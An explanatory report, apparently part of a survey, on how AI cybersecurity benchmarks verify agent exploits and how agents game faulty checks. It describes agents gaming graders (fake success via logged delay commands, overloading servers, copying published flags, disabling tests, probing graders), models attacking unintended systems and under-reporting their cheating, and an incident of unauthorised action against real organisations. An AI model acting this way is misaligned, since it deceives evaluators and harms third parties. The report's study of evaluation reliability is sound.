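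Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built the 40 tasks in *CVE-Bench* from critical-rated CVE entries published over six weeks of 2024. They also wrote or reproduced a working exploit for each flaw. Setting up an application and its exploit usually took 5 to 24 hours of work. The working exploits show that the tasks can be solved, but not that the check is hard to fool.

In the one-day setting, the agent gets the public description of the flaw. In the zero-day setting, it gets only the application's address, basic instructions where needed, and a list of eight goals:

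- make the site stop responding;
- read files on the server;
- create a file on the server;
- read a protected database table;
- change the database;
- log in as the administrator;
- raise an ordinary user's privileges;
- make the server send a request to a forbidden address.

In CVE-Bench, an agent succeeds if it reaches any one of the attack goals. The check mostly examines the state of the system, for example by comparing the data an agent submits with the real contents of the database table, or by looking up when the administrator last logged in. With GPT-4o, the best agents succeeded on up to 13% of tasks in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting.

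Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses attacks that cause kinds of harm it doesn't test for. It also doesn't establish which flaw the agent used. In a payroll application, an agent broke in through the login form, although the CVE record describes a flaw on a different page. The attack was real, so it's fair to count it as a success when measuring whether the agent can break in, but it's a false positive when measuring whether the agent can exploit the flaw in the record.

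### Outcome validity and task validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which lists what to examine in any benchmark for AI agents. The checklist is based on two conditions, outcome validity and task validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if its check reports success when and only when the agent has completed the task. It has task validity if an agent can complete the task when and only when it has the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

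Two of CVE-Bench's smaller faults show the difference between a check that reports the wrong outcome and a task that requires no attacking skill. On two tasks, the check counted a failed login attempt as a success. In the payroll application, an agent could open the administrator's page without logging in, so it could really reach the page without any skill at attacking.

The second kind of fault can badly distort a score. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, and the check for these tasks only confirms that nothing has changed. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o scores. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used benchmarks and found outcome faults in seven and task faults in seven. Cybench, the only security benchmark of the ten, had neither. Its agents must submit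 a specific answer that is too complex to guess.

Faulty checks can also make scores too low. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, and this lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

Several people who developed the checklist had also built CVE-Bench. It wasn't one of the ten, but they used it to show how the checklist could improve a benchmark. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes the resulting corrections.

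### The delay command and the forbidden server

The larger fault concerned time-based SQL injection, which attackers use when they can't see the query results. The attacker injects a condition and a command to wait a few seconds if it is true. The response time then shows whether the condition is true, so the attacker can work out the data piece by piece.

The old check searched the database's log for the delay command. But the log records what the database received, and the database may not run all of it. If the first half of an "and" condition is false, the database can skip the second half, including any delay command there. An agent could therefore pass without learning anything. Version 2.0 requires the agent to extract data from a particular column.

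The new check also raises the standard of proof. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the attacker's text has become part of the database command, so the application does have the flaw and the attack has reached it. This might have counted as a success under the looser standard that Zhao and colleagues describe, in which causing a syntax error can be enough. CVE-Bench's stated goal was to read the data, so rejecting the attack is reasonable. But some of the attacks that the new check rejects may have demonstrated a real flaw without reading the data.

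The other main fault was in the check for contact with the forbidden address. It recorded a success if anything contacted the server there, including the agents themselves, which could reach it over the test's internal network. The developers became suspicious when an agent using GPT-4o kept succeeding on a fairly complex task that required it to build a malicious website. They changed the server to accept traffic only from the application under attack.

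| Goal | What the old check accepted | What version 2.0 requires | Tasks affected | Largest reported drop in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the database by timing | A delay command in the log | Data from a particular column | 9 | 32.5% |
| Make the server contact a forbidden address | Contact from anywhere | Contact from the application | 3 | 10% |

The July paper classifies the second fault as a task validity fault because the agents had found a shortcut. It could equally be called an outcome fault, since the goal was to make the application send the request and it never did. The July paper and the version 2.0 announcement also list the database fault under different checklist items, which suggests that classifying a faulty check takes judgement too.

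### What the 33% measures

Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced overestimation in CVE-Bench by 33 percentage points. This appears to be the 32.5-point drop from the database fix, rounded up. The version 2.0 announcement gives 32.5 points as the largest drop, so the figure shouldn't be read as an average across agents. Both publications state the size of the drop in the text but show the success rates before and after each fix only in charts.

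The drops look too large for the number of tasks affected. Nine tasks are 22.5% of 40, so changing the check on them could lower an agent's score by at most 22.5 points, but the reported drop is 32.5. Three tasks are 7.5% of 40, but the reported drop is 10%. The July paper states that its experiments have no random element, which would rule out differences between runs as the cause. The percentages may cover only some of the 40 tasks, or the counts of affected tasks may be wrong, but neither publication explains the mismatch.

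The 33% also can't be subtracted from the scores in the original paper, because the best score in March 2025 was 25% and an agent can't lose 32.5 points unless it scored at least that much. The developers must have measured the drop with different agents or a different state of the benchmark. The March paper describes comparing the data an agent submitted with the real table, which is much closer to the corrected check. It doesn't appear to mention searching the log for a delay command, so someone looking for the fault would have needed to read the code.

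The explanation of each fault is convincing without the percentages, because anyone who knows databases can see why a line in a log doesn't prove that a command ran, but the size of the overestimate is much less certain.

### The experts who confirmed it

The July paper says that cybersecurity experts confirmed the 33% reduction. It doesn't say who they were, whether they were outside the team, how many took part, what they examined or whether anyone measured their agreement. The version 2.0 announcement doesn't mention them.

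What they examined matters most. If they confirmed only that the old checks were faulty, one competent person could have done it by reading the code and a few log entries, and a measure of agreement would add little. Confirming the size of the reduction would take much more work, because someone would have to decide whether each attack that passed the old check and failed the new one had really failed. PoCGen's and PoVSmith's labellers did the same kind of work, and here too it matters how many people labelled each case and how often they disagreed.

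Without those details, the experts' confirmation is weak support for the 33% figure. It might have been good evidence, particularly if the experts had looked at the individual attacks and could explain why the drop is larger than seems possible given the number of affected tasks.

### Reading a score with its version

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported results on version 2.1 in May, which appear to be the most recent on any corrected version. Its system rewrites an agent's instructions and tools after each failed attempt. Its scores are far below the one in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published three months earlier.

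| Model and agent | Version | Setting | Tasks | Attempts per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | Zero-day | 34 | 1, averaged over 3 runs | 90% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 1.0 | Zero-day | 34 | 1, averaged over 3 runs | 87% |
| Kimi-K2.5, simple agent | 2.1 | Zero-day | 40 | 1, averaged over 16 runs | 18.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5, CyberEvolver | 2.1 | Zero-day | 40 | Up to 16 | 37.5% |
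| Kimi-K2.5, CyberEvolver | 2.1 | One-day | 40 | Up to 16 | 45% |

The gap can't all be attributed to the corrected checks. Kimi-K2.5 is a different, open-weight model, the agent software differs, and OpenAI left out six tasks that it had trouble setting up. Measuring the effect of the corrections would require results for the same model and agent on both versions, which nobody seems to have published.

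A rough calculation suggests that most of GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% success rate could be genuine. That rate corresponds to about 31 of the 34 tasks, and the two main faults affected at most 12 tasks. If the model passed all 12 and none of those passes was genuine, its success rate would still be about 55%. Also discounting the three tasks with login faults lowers the rate to about 46%. The true rate is probably a good deal higher, because a model that can solve most of the other tasks would probably solve some of the faulty ones properly too.

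The calculation doesn't cover every fault. Version 1.0 stored the secrets that agents had to find in its public code, so a model could in principle have learned some of them in training. Version 2.0 generates new secrets for each run. It also separates three tasks that used the same version of one application and that an agent could previously solve all at once.

With its 90% on CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the company's main cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI treated it as highly capable in cybersecurity and added safeguards. An inflated score would have made OpenAI more cautious than necessary. Using an inflated score to argue that a defensive tool works would be more dangerous.

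OpenAI used version 1.0 again in March 2026 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex. Keeping the old version lets a company compare its new models with its earlier ones, but makes it harder to compare them with anyone else's results. *CVEBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's copy of the benchmark, started from earlier code, and the original has changed since. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* also has a section on CVE-Bench. A score from any of these means little without the version, the setting and the number of attempts.

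### One mistake in every grade

CVE-Bench's results depend on human judgement as much as PoCGen's do, but people make that judgement earlier, when they design the check. Someone decided that a delay command in a log was good enough evidence, and the check applied that decision to every agent that attempted the nine tasks. The command-injection check that PoCEvolve corrected in PoCGen had the same kind of fault. A labeller reading the logs, by contrast, might miss that a command never ran in one case and notice it in the next.

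Repeating a test doesn't remove this kind of error. Averaging three runs, as OpenAI did, makes a score depend less on luck, but a faulty check can give the same wrong result in all three. More attempts can even make the error worse, as with PoCGen's rounds of refinement.

A faulty check also doesn't benefit all agents equally. In the March 2025 results, reading the database accounted for 68% of T-Agent's zero-day successes and none of AutoGPT's. T-Agent used sqlmap, a public tool that automatically searches for SQL injection and routinely tries delay commands. A check that accepts any delay command in the log would favour an agent with this tool, even if the agent wasn't trying to cheat. The fault could therefore change which agent ranks first as well as raise scores. A human labeller's scattered mistakes are less likely to favour one agent, although a labeller who prefers a particular tool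 could have a similar effect.

An automatic check's mistakes are easier to find and fix because they are regular. The fault with the forbidden server was discovered because a fairly weak model succeeded so consistently on a hard task, and a single change to the server closed the shortcut on all three tasks. Scattered mistakes in labels leave no such pattern, and finding them usually means having someone label the cases again. But people notice a regular mistake only if the results look implausible. As models improve, success on a hard task becomes less surprising, and a shortcut that looked suspicious with GPT-4o could easily pass for skill in a stronger model.

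## A runtime check plus a second judgement: ExploitGym and SmartPoC

CVE-Bench's check can show that an agent broke into an application, but not which flaw it used. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge that. The benchmark contains 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. In CyberGym, also led by Zhun Wang, an agent only has to crash the program. In ExploitGym, the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have.

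### A captured secret and a model judge

Each test system holds a freshly generated secret that the agent has no permission to read. The agent can get it only by running code with higher privileges, so submitting the secret is good evidence that an exploit worked.

A secret that never changes is weaker evidence that an exploit worked. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes two runs in other benchmarks where agents submitted the right secret without attacking the target. In one, the model called the challenge "well-known" and produced the secret from its own reasoning. In the other, on Cybench, the agent couldn't reach the target, so it found a published solution and took the secret from it. Neither shortcut would work in ExploitGym, which uses fresh secrets.

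The judge then receives the full record of the agent's run, the files the agent wrote, the description of the flaw and the original input, and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. The judge is also an agent and can search this material over many steps, because Wang and colleagues thought a single question to a model wouldn't be enough. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes a simpler method, in which a replay shows whether the kernel crashes and a model decides in one response, without tools, whether the claimed defect caused the crash.

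| Model | Secrets captured | Counted as successes | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 (31%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 (43%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 (17%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 (58%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 (33%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 (64%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 (22%) |
| Total | 575 | 369 | 206 (36%) |

In the 206 rejected captures, the agents really did get the secret, unlike in the fakes in PoC-Gym. Wang and colleagues read some of these runs and found two patterns. Usually, while studying the intended flaw, the agent noticed a nearby one that was easier to exploit. Less often, it decided that the intended flaw couldn't be exploited and searched the program for another. The judge should also reject copies of known public exploits, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many captures were rejected for each reason.

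As with the payroll application in CVE-Bench, these captures should count if the score is meant to measure breaking in, but not if it is meant to measure exploiting one particular flaw. The choice also affects how the models compare, since Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 8% on captures and by 31% on successes.

### How far to trust the judge

To test the judge, two authors independently labelled 59 runs that had captured the secret, then settled their disagreements and dropped one run that neither could decide. Of the other 58, 30 had used the intended flaw and 28 had not. With GPT-5.5, the judge matched the human labels on all 58. With Claude Opus 4.6, it matched them on 56 (a kappa of 0.93) and wrongly accepted exploits for unrelated flaws in the other two.

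This is far better than the 68% that GPT-5.1 reached as a judge in PoVSmith. The models are newer, but the job is also narrower, because the secret has already shown that the exploit worked and the judge only has to identify which flaw it used. The record of the run probably makes this easier, since an agent that switches to another flaw often writes that it is doing so.

Still, 58 runs is a small sample. A judge that was wrong 5% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 58 right. Wang and colleagues don't appear to report how often the two authors agreed before discussion, or whether those two had already seen the judges' verdicts.

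For five of the seven models, both judges scored every capture. They agreed on 294 of 313 (94%), and people decided the other 19. Human review therefore missed any capture that both judges got wrong in the same way. Anthropic ran the experiments for the other two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and only the Claude judge scored their 262 captures. The top-scoring model's results therefore depend on the judge that made both mistakes in the human check, with no second judge to trigger a human review. That judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also scoring its own runs and those of another Anthropic model.

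This probably doesn't change which model came first. The Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 unrelated exploits, or 7%. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1% to 24%, but even at 24%, Mythos Preview would still have about 136 successes, compared with GPT-5.5's 120. This assumes that Mythos Preview's runs are no harder to judge than the ones people checked.

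### SmartPoC: a model writes the check

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SmartPoC*, use a model at an earlier stage, to write the runtime check itself. SmartPoC tests reported flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Many of these flaws break a rule specific to one contract, such as who may own a particular token, so no single sign of success fits them all. SmartPoC builds a separate check for each PoC:

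1. A model picks out the functions that the flaw report mentions, and SmartPoC adds closely related ones.
2. The model writes a test that carries out the attack. A fixed program corrects common errors and removes any function in the test that duplicates one in the contract. If the test fails to compile or run, the model sees the errors and tries again, up to five attempts in all.
3. The model chooses an action and a value that the attack should affect, using only the contract's public functions. It then inserts the same action before and after the attack, and the test records the value each time.
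4. SmartPoC runs the test and compares the two values.

Suppose a vulnerability reportedly lets any user become an administrator. The test calls an administrator-only function in the contract, carries out the attack and calls the function again. If the first call fails and the second succeeds, the attack has changed the user's access. With a PoC that only prints a success message, both calls would fail.

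In the November 2025 version, a model reads the recorded values and gives the final verdict. A revised version from 2026 keeps a final sanity check by a model, but Chen and colleagues argue there that execution determines the result and that SmartPoC doesn't use a model as a judge. That is only partly true, because a model still chooses which value the execution check watches for a change. If the model chose a balance that any ordinary payment changes, a PoC could pass without exploiting anything.

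### What the experts upheld

For the revised version, two experts reviewed SmartPoC's confirmations on two sets of known flaws. They upheld 117 of 119 (98.32%) on SmartBugs-Vul, which has 139 flaws of standard types, and 365 of 370 (98.65%) on FORGE-Vul, which has 428 serious flaws from professional audit reports. Chen and colleagues don't state whether the experts saw SmartPoC's verdict before judging, but an expert who receives only confirmed cases can infer the verdict anyway.

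The 2025 version counted all 119 and all 370 confirmations as correct because every contract in the two sets was supposed to contain the reported flaw. If these are the same PoCs, the experts found only seven that had passed without properly demonstrating the flaw. Nobody could have identified those seven from the datasets' labels alone.

It is also easier to get a high share of confirmations upheld when the flaws are already known. Automatic analysis tools raise many false alarms, and when SmartPoC tested their findings, the experts upheld only 75–80% of its confirmations. LLMVD.js's results fell similarly when its developers moved from benchmark packages to new ones. In the 2025 version of SmartPoC, people upheld 124 of 130 sampled confirmations of tool findings (95%). The later reviewers may have been stricter, or the findings may have been different. Either way, the 98% figures are a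 poor guide to how SmartPoC would perform on a developer's unsorted warnings.

### A PoC that changes its target

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a PoC might pass because it changed what the contract does. The model could redefine an important function, bypass the intended code path, or add logic that makes the check succeed. Comparing values before and after the attack would not catch this, because both values would come from the altered contract. The imitation of an unpacking routine in PoC-Gym was the same kind of fake.

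Removing duplicate functions handles the obvious cases but can miss subtler ones. In an invented example, a lending contract gets a token's price from a second contract. The test replaces the second contract with its own version, which returns an absurd price, and the lender pays out far too much. The lender's code is unchanged and the money really moves, but this is a genuine exploit only if an attacker could influence the real price, which the run can't show.

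There is some evidence that SmartPoC rarely makes this mistake. For the 2025 version, Chen and colleagues repaired 79 contracts and ran SmartPoC on them with the original flaw reports. It confirmed none of the reports. A PoC that brought its own vulnerable code would probably have passed on a repaired contract too, so such PoCs can't be very common, although zero out of 79 is compatible with a rate of nearly 4%. The test wouldn't reveal a PoC that changes the target in some other way and still needs the original flaw to work.

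### Exploits that the check misses

The experts reviewed only SmartPoC's confirmations. This partial verification couldn't show how many genuine exploits SmartPoC had rejected. For the 2025 version, people had also inspected samples of rejections. On one dataset, they upheld 54 of 55 confirmations but found that 9 of 52 rejections were wrong.

In the two sets of known flaws, the PoCs that experts upheld cover 84% and 85%, leaving 22 and 63 flaws without a valid confirmation. In many of these cases the model never wrote a working test, so not all 85 are genuine exploits that the check rejected. Of the 78 failures broken down in the 2025 version, 35 came from writing and running the test, 7 from inserting the check, and 36 from PoCs that ran without producing the expected change. Chen and colleagues describe these 36 as false PoCs, but a genuine exploit would fail in the same way if the model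 had chosen the wrong value to watch. Among findings from recently published contracts, one of the two main causes of wrong rejections was a PoC that had recorded nothing for the check to read.

The best way to count the exploits a check misses is to run it on exploits known to work. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in mobile apps, does this. Its developers replayed 24 of their own exploits with no agent involved, and the standard checks caught 19 (79%). Four of the five missed exploits had a real effect that the checks weren't set up to detect, and the fifth needed a live victim to open something. A different set of exploits could give a different figure, but this test can measure missed exploits, while an expert review of confirmations can't.

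ExploitGym has no such measurement and lacks a working reference exploit for some flaws. An agent that gains control of a program's memory but doesn't run code counts as a failure. The judge can't correct this because it reads only runs that captured the secret.

### Fixed checks instead of a judge

Lee and Brumley (2026) avoid model judges in *EXPLOITBENCH* because they consider them biased and inconsistent. Their benchmark covers 41 flaws in V8 and gives separate credit for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. For example, to get credit for reading memory, an exploit has to return a random number that the check has just put there. The check runs three rounds with different random values, and the exploit must succeed in all three.

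This stops an agent from finding a memory address once and copying it into the exploit. It also gives unreliable exploits too little credit, as Lee and Brumley intended. An exploit that works 80% of the time passes three independent rounds only 51% of the time. But the rule is less strict than this suggests, because the agent can submit as often as it likes and keeps whatever credit it earns. Five submissions would raise its chance of passing at least once to about 97%.

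After the runs, Lee and Brumley used an automatic audit, with no model involved, to look for eleven kinds of problem, and they spot-checked some records by hand. In 615 runs, the audit found 429 PoCs with copied or guessed addresses, none of which had earned credit, and 19 attempts to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges. Nine models with three runs on each of 41 flaws should have produced 1,107 runs in the main setting, so the reported audit covers little more than half. Lee and Brumley don't appear to say which runs it covers.

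ExploitBench's fixed checks also don't fully establish whether an exploit used the intended flaw, which is the question ExploitGym gives to its judge. A random number read from memory is the same whichever flaw the exploit used to read it. ExploitBench compares crashes on the vulnerable and repaired versions of V8, but it appears to test the more advanced capabilities only on the vulnerable one, so an exploit for another flaw in that version could earn full credit. ExploitGym's 206 rejected captures suggest that this is a real possibility, although ExploitBench shows agents the repair, which makes the intended flaw easier to find and use.

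*Antiproof* describes a system that addresses some of these questions before any exploit runs. A model reviews each test environment and must confirm, among other things, that an attacker could reach the affected component and that the target, not the PoC, produces the evidence. People then review the environment too.

In a scan of 50 widely used projects, Antiproof's checks accepted 510 exploits. Its developers had time to choose only 100 findings for manual review, and they don't report how many the review confirmed. They had received 12 CVE identifiers by July 2026, which shows that outsiders accepted some of the findings but doesn't give an error rate. They also note that a rejected exploit doesn't prove that an attack is impossible.

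People make decisions at different points in each system:

| System | Writing the check | Reviewing the check | Reviewing the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | People choose the secret as the sign of success | Two authors test the model judges on 58 runs | People settle the 19 cases where the judges disagree |
| SmartPoC | People write the general procedure, and a model writes each check | No human review before the check runs | Two experts review confirmations for the evaluation |
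| ExploitBench | People write a fixed check for each capability | People refine the checks after finding cheats in early prototypes | People spot-check records after an automatic audit |
| Antiproof | People define one check for each attacker capability | Models and people review the checks and test environments | People review 100 selected findings |

SmartPoC's users are in the weakest position, because when they run it on another contract, a model writes each PoC a new check that nobody has read. The experts' 98% applies only to the checks they reviewed.

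## Reading the transcript after a success: CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

ExploitGym's judge reads the full record of a run because a captured secret doesn't show how the agent got it. Many security tests for agents have no such judge. In a capture-the-flag task, an agent has to find a secret string in a simulated system, and the test passes any run that submits the right string, even if the agent copied it from a web page instead of breaking into the system.

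The difference shows up in the transcript, the full record of what the agent did. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a transcript contains the task's instructions, the model's comments and reasoning, the tools it called and what they returned. A reader can see, for example, whether the agent opened a published solution just before submitting the secret. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that better test design can't replace reading transcripts, because evaluators can't foresee every shortcut an agent might find.

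Transcripts can also show why a model failed. In an early review, AISI collected 6,390 transcripts from nine models' attempts at 71 security tasks. One model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its runs, so its score was a poor measure of its ability. But many of the transcripts were over 10,000 words long, and no team can carefully read thousands of documents that long after every test.

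### Published answers and gamed graders

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, used language models to search its old transcripts for cheating. People then checked each case where cheating appeared to have led to a success. Hamin and Edelman summarised the results for CAISI in late 2025.

They describe two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task.

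| Benchmark | What the agents did | Type | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found secrets or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check in the code to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Took the server down without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

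SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software. Cybench uses challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors have published solutions to many of them online.

Most of the percentages represent very few runs. CAISI lists five models with one attempt at each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In those 2,490 runs, it found two cases of solution contamination and five of grader gaming. On Cybench it found four cases, three from GPT-5 and one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

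CVE-Bench had a much higher rate. CAISI's version has 15 tasks, some public and some private. Like the public version, it checked only for an effect on the server, not which flaw the agent had used. When the goal was to make the server stop responding, an agent could pass by overloading it. Several models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4, passed without using the intended flaw, often on the same few tasks. This suggests the problem lay at least as much in the tasks as in the models. CAISI planned to adopt the corrections in CVE-Bench v2.0.

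These percentages are shares of all runs, so the shares of successful runs must be higher. For example, if agents had passed a quarter of the CVE-Bench runs, 4.8% of all runs would be 19% of the successful ones.

*Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, an independent audit of public transcripts, found that 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) had used published solutions. This rate is more than ten times CAISI's 0.3%, but much of the gap could come from dividing by successful runs instead of all runs. Removing 3.4% of a model's successes would lower a score of 50% to about 48%. The effect could be larger for an individual model if the 16 runs came from only a few models.

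Zhu and colleagues had found no fault in Cybench, partly because its secrets are too complex to guess. CAISI's transcripts support that, since all 14 models shown tried guessing on at least one task and none ever succeeded. But an agent with internet access can look for the answers online instead. So whether Cybench measures hacking skill depends on how the evaluators run it as well as how its developers built it.

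### How people refined the search

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models read each transcript along with the original score, the intended solution, a list of known forms of cheating on that benchmark, and examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model flagged any cheating it found, with a reason, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

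The early instructions deliberately made the models report too much. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the examples of reporting every internet search or every success that differed from the expected solution. People read the reported transcripts and rewrote the instructions to exclude the false alarms. They also looked for transcripts on which the models disagreed, since these often revealed an unclear rule.

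Some of the false alarms came from missing information. The models had trouble determining from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the result. On capture-the-flag tasks, the models misclassified legitimate solutions as shortcuts because competition organisers hide secrets in many ways. Their verdicts became much more reliable once CAISI also gave them the official solutions.

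A solution file could also mislead a reviewer, since an agent may find a legitimate route the task's author never considered. CAISI's human check should catch many of these cases, but CAISI doesn't appear to have reported how many people checked each case or how often they agreed.

That matters more for SWE-bench Verified, where people had to decide whether a repair that passed the tests would "clearly fail" in real use. Two programmers could reasonably disagree about that, whereas anyone can confirm that an agent opened a walkthrough and copied the secret from it.

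### The runs that nobody flagged

CAISI's human reviewers checked only the runs that the models had flagged, so Hamin and Edelman give their rates as lower bounds.

Starting with a suspicious search reduces the number of missed cases but doesn't show how many remain. The confidence threshold may also have excluded some, because a shortcut that only one of the three models detected could easily have had an average score below 5.

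*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide with contributors from AISI, CAISI and other evaluators, recommends that people also read a sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag. When cheating is rare, even a large sample can miss it. CAISI found four cases on Cybench, a rate of 0.3%, which implies about 1,300 runs. If people had read 300 of the unflagged runs at random and found nothing, the true rate among the rest could still have been 1%, or about a dozen missed cases, three times as many as CAISI found.

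Dubois and colleagues also advise that people checking a search tool shouldn't see its verdicts first, and that several people should label anything subjective. CAISI designed its tool to point reviewers to suspicious messages, which saves a lot of time but could anchor their judgement. In the guide's worked example, a search for runs where a model refused to do the task, a single researcher labelled the transcripts because refusals are "relatively objective".

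Letting outsiders dispute results can correct some mistakes. The developers of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark for agents, announced that a model judge would check every passing run for shortcuts and that submitters could challenge its findings. Submitters have good reason to challenge a false accusation but no reason to report a shortcut the judge missed, so their challenges will tend to raise scores. The judge also won't check failed runs, even though those runs can reveal faulty tasks.

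Kirgis and colleagues used models and then people to look for such tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. On the remaining 25, 13 models succeeded five times out of five at an average rate of 40.0%, compared with 20.8% on the full set. Part of that rise could reflect easier tasks. Reviewing only the passing runs would have missed the problem.

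### Attempts in the UK institute's tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. AISI defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden, taken to reach the goal through a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. Its security tasks require models to hack, but only within set limits, and nobody told the models to cheat.

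All five models tried to. AISI shows the rates in a chart, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists them:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With that many runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but chance could explain the gaps between adjacent models in the table.

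Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the test software for the answer. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. A model working on it tried to reach AISI's own test systems from outside and triggered a security alert.

Subtracting these percentages from the models' scores would be a mistake, because an attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it works and the evaluators count the run as a success. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successful cheating. AISI doesn't appear to state how many of the attempts would have earned a pass, so its 8–14% and CAISI's 0.1–4.8% measure different things.

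AISI used a model to find cheating attempts and relied on people to keep cheating from distorting the scores. The model read each run's reasoning and actions and labelled any cheating. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already found, to estimate how much it missed. This is more than CAISI reported doing. However, the test can't measure how often the model misses cheating that people also overlook, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds too.

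Separately, people review transcripts for all the capability results that AISI publishes. AISI states that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without being caught, but it would say the same if a shortcut had fooled the reviewers.

Asking the models would be much quicker, but it worked badly. When AISI asked about their attempts, the models didn't reliably admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases. A reviewer therefore has to examine what the agent did rather than rely on its account.

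### When a shortcut is a success

AISI's definition relies mostly on the task's scope and rules, while CAISI's relies on what the evaluators meant to measure. CAISI's *Background* explains that a result is misleading if the agent took an unintended route, even if it broke no rule and didn't understand that it was doing something wrong.

CAISI's instructions to agents didn't always match its intentions. It hadn't told them not to look up solutions in Cybench, or that they had to use the named flaw in CVE-Bench. An agent that overloaded the server had arguably done what it was asked, yet CAISI counted the run as cheating. The CVE-Bench instructions were also too strict in limiting agents to the files provided, since CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. An agent that did so broke the rule, but its result was no less valid.

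CAISI has since rewritten the instructions. Agents may inspect the source code but may not look up exploits or detailed analyses of the flaw, and causing the right effect by another route counts as a failure. The clearer rules also helped the reviewers, because the search tool raised fewer false alarms.

Rules can settle what counts in a test, but a real attacker doesn't have to follow them. Someone who wants a website offline doesn't care whether the attack used a particular CVE. Kirgis and colleagues call this the "a win is a win" objection, which holds that succeeding by an unexpected route is still a sign of an agent's ability. They reply that a test exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the setting changed slightly.

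That reply is strongest for published answers. The secret in an old competition task is online only because the competition is over, and finding it doesn't help against a new target. Overloading a server is different, because the method could work on other servers even though it doesn't use the flaw in the CVE record. Looking up a public exploit for a known flaw is harder to classify. A test of how much harm an agent could cause should probably allow it, because attackers do it all the time, but a test of whether the agent can write an exploit itself should not.

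Evaluators face the same choice when they decide on internet access. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but lets agents in security tests install software and visit approved sites, because some had used the internet legitimately to read documentation. Limits that are too tight can make a test underestimate what a model could do in real use. AISI has tested models with open internet access to learn whether they could be misused for cyberattacks, but this access also carries risks. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that during a security test in July 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

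The choice of what to count can affect the result more than anything else. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
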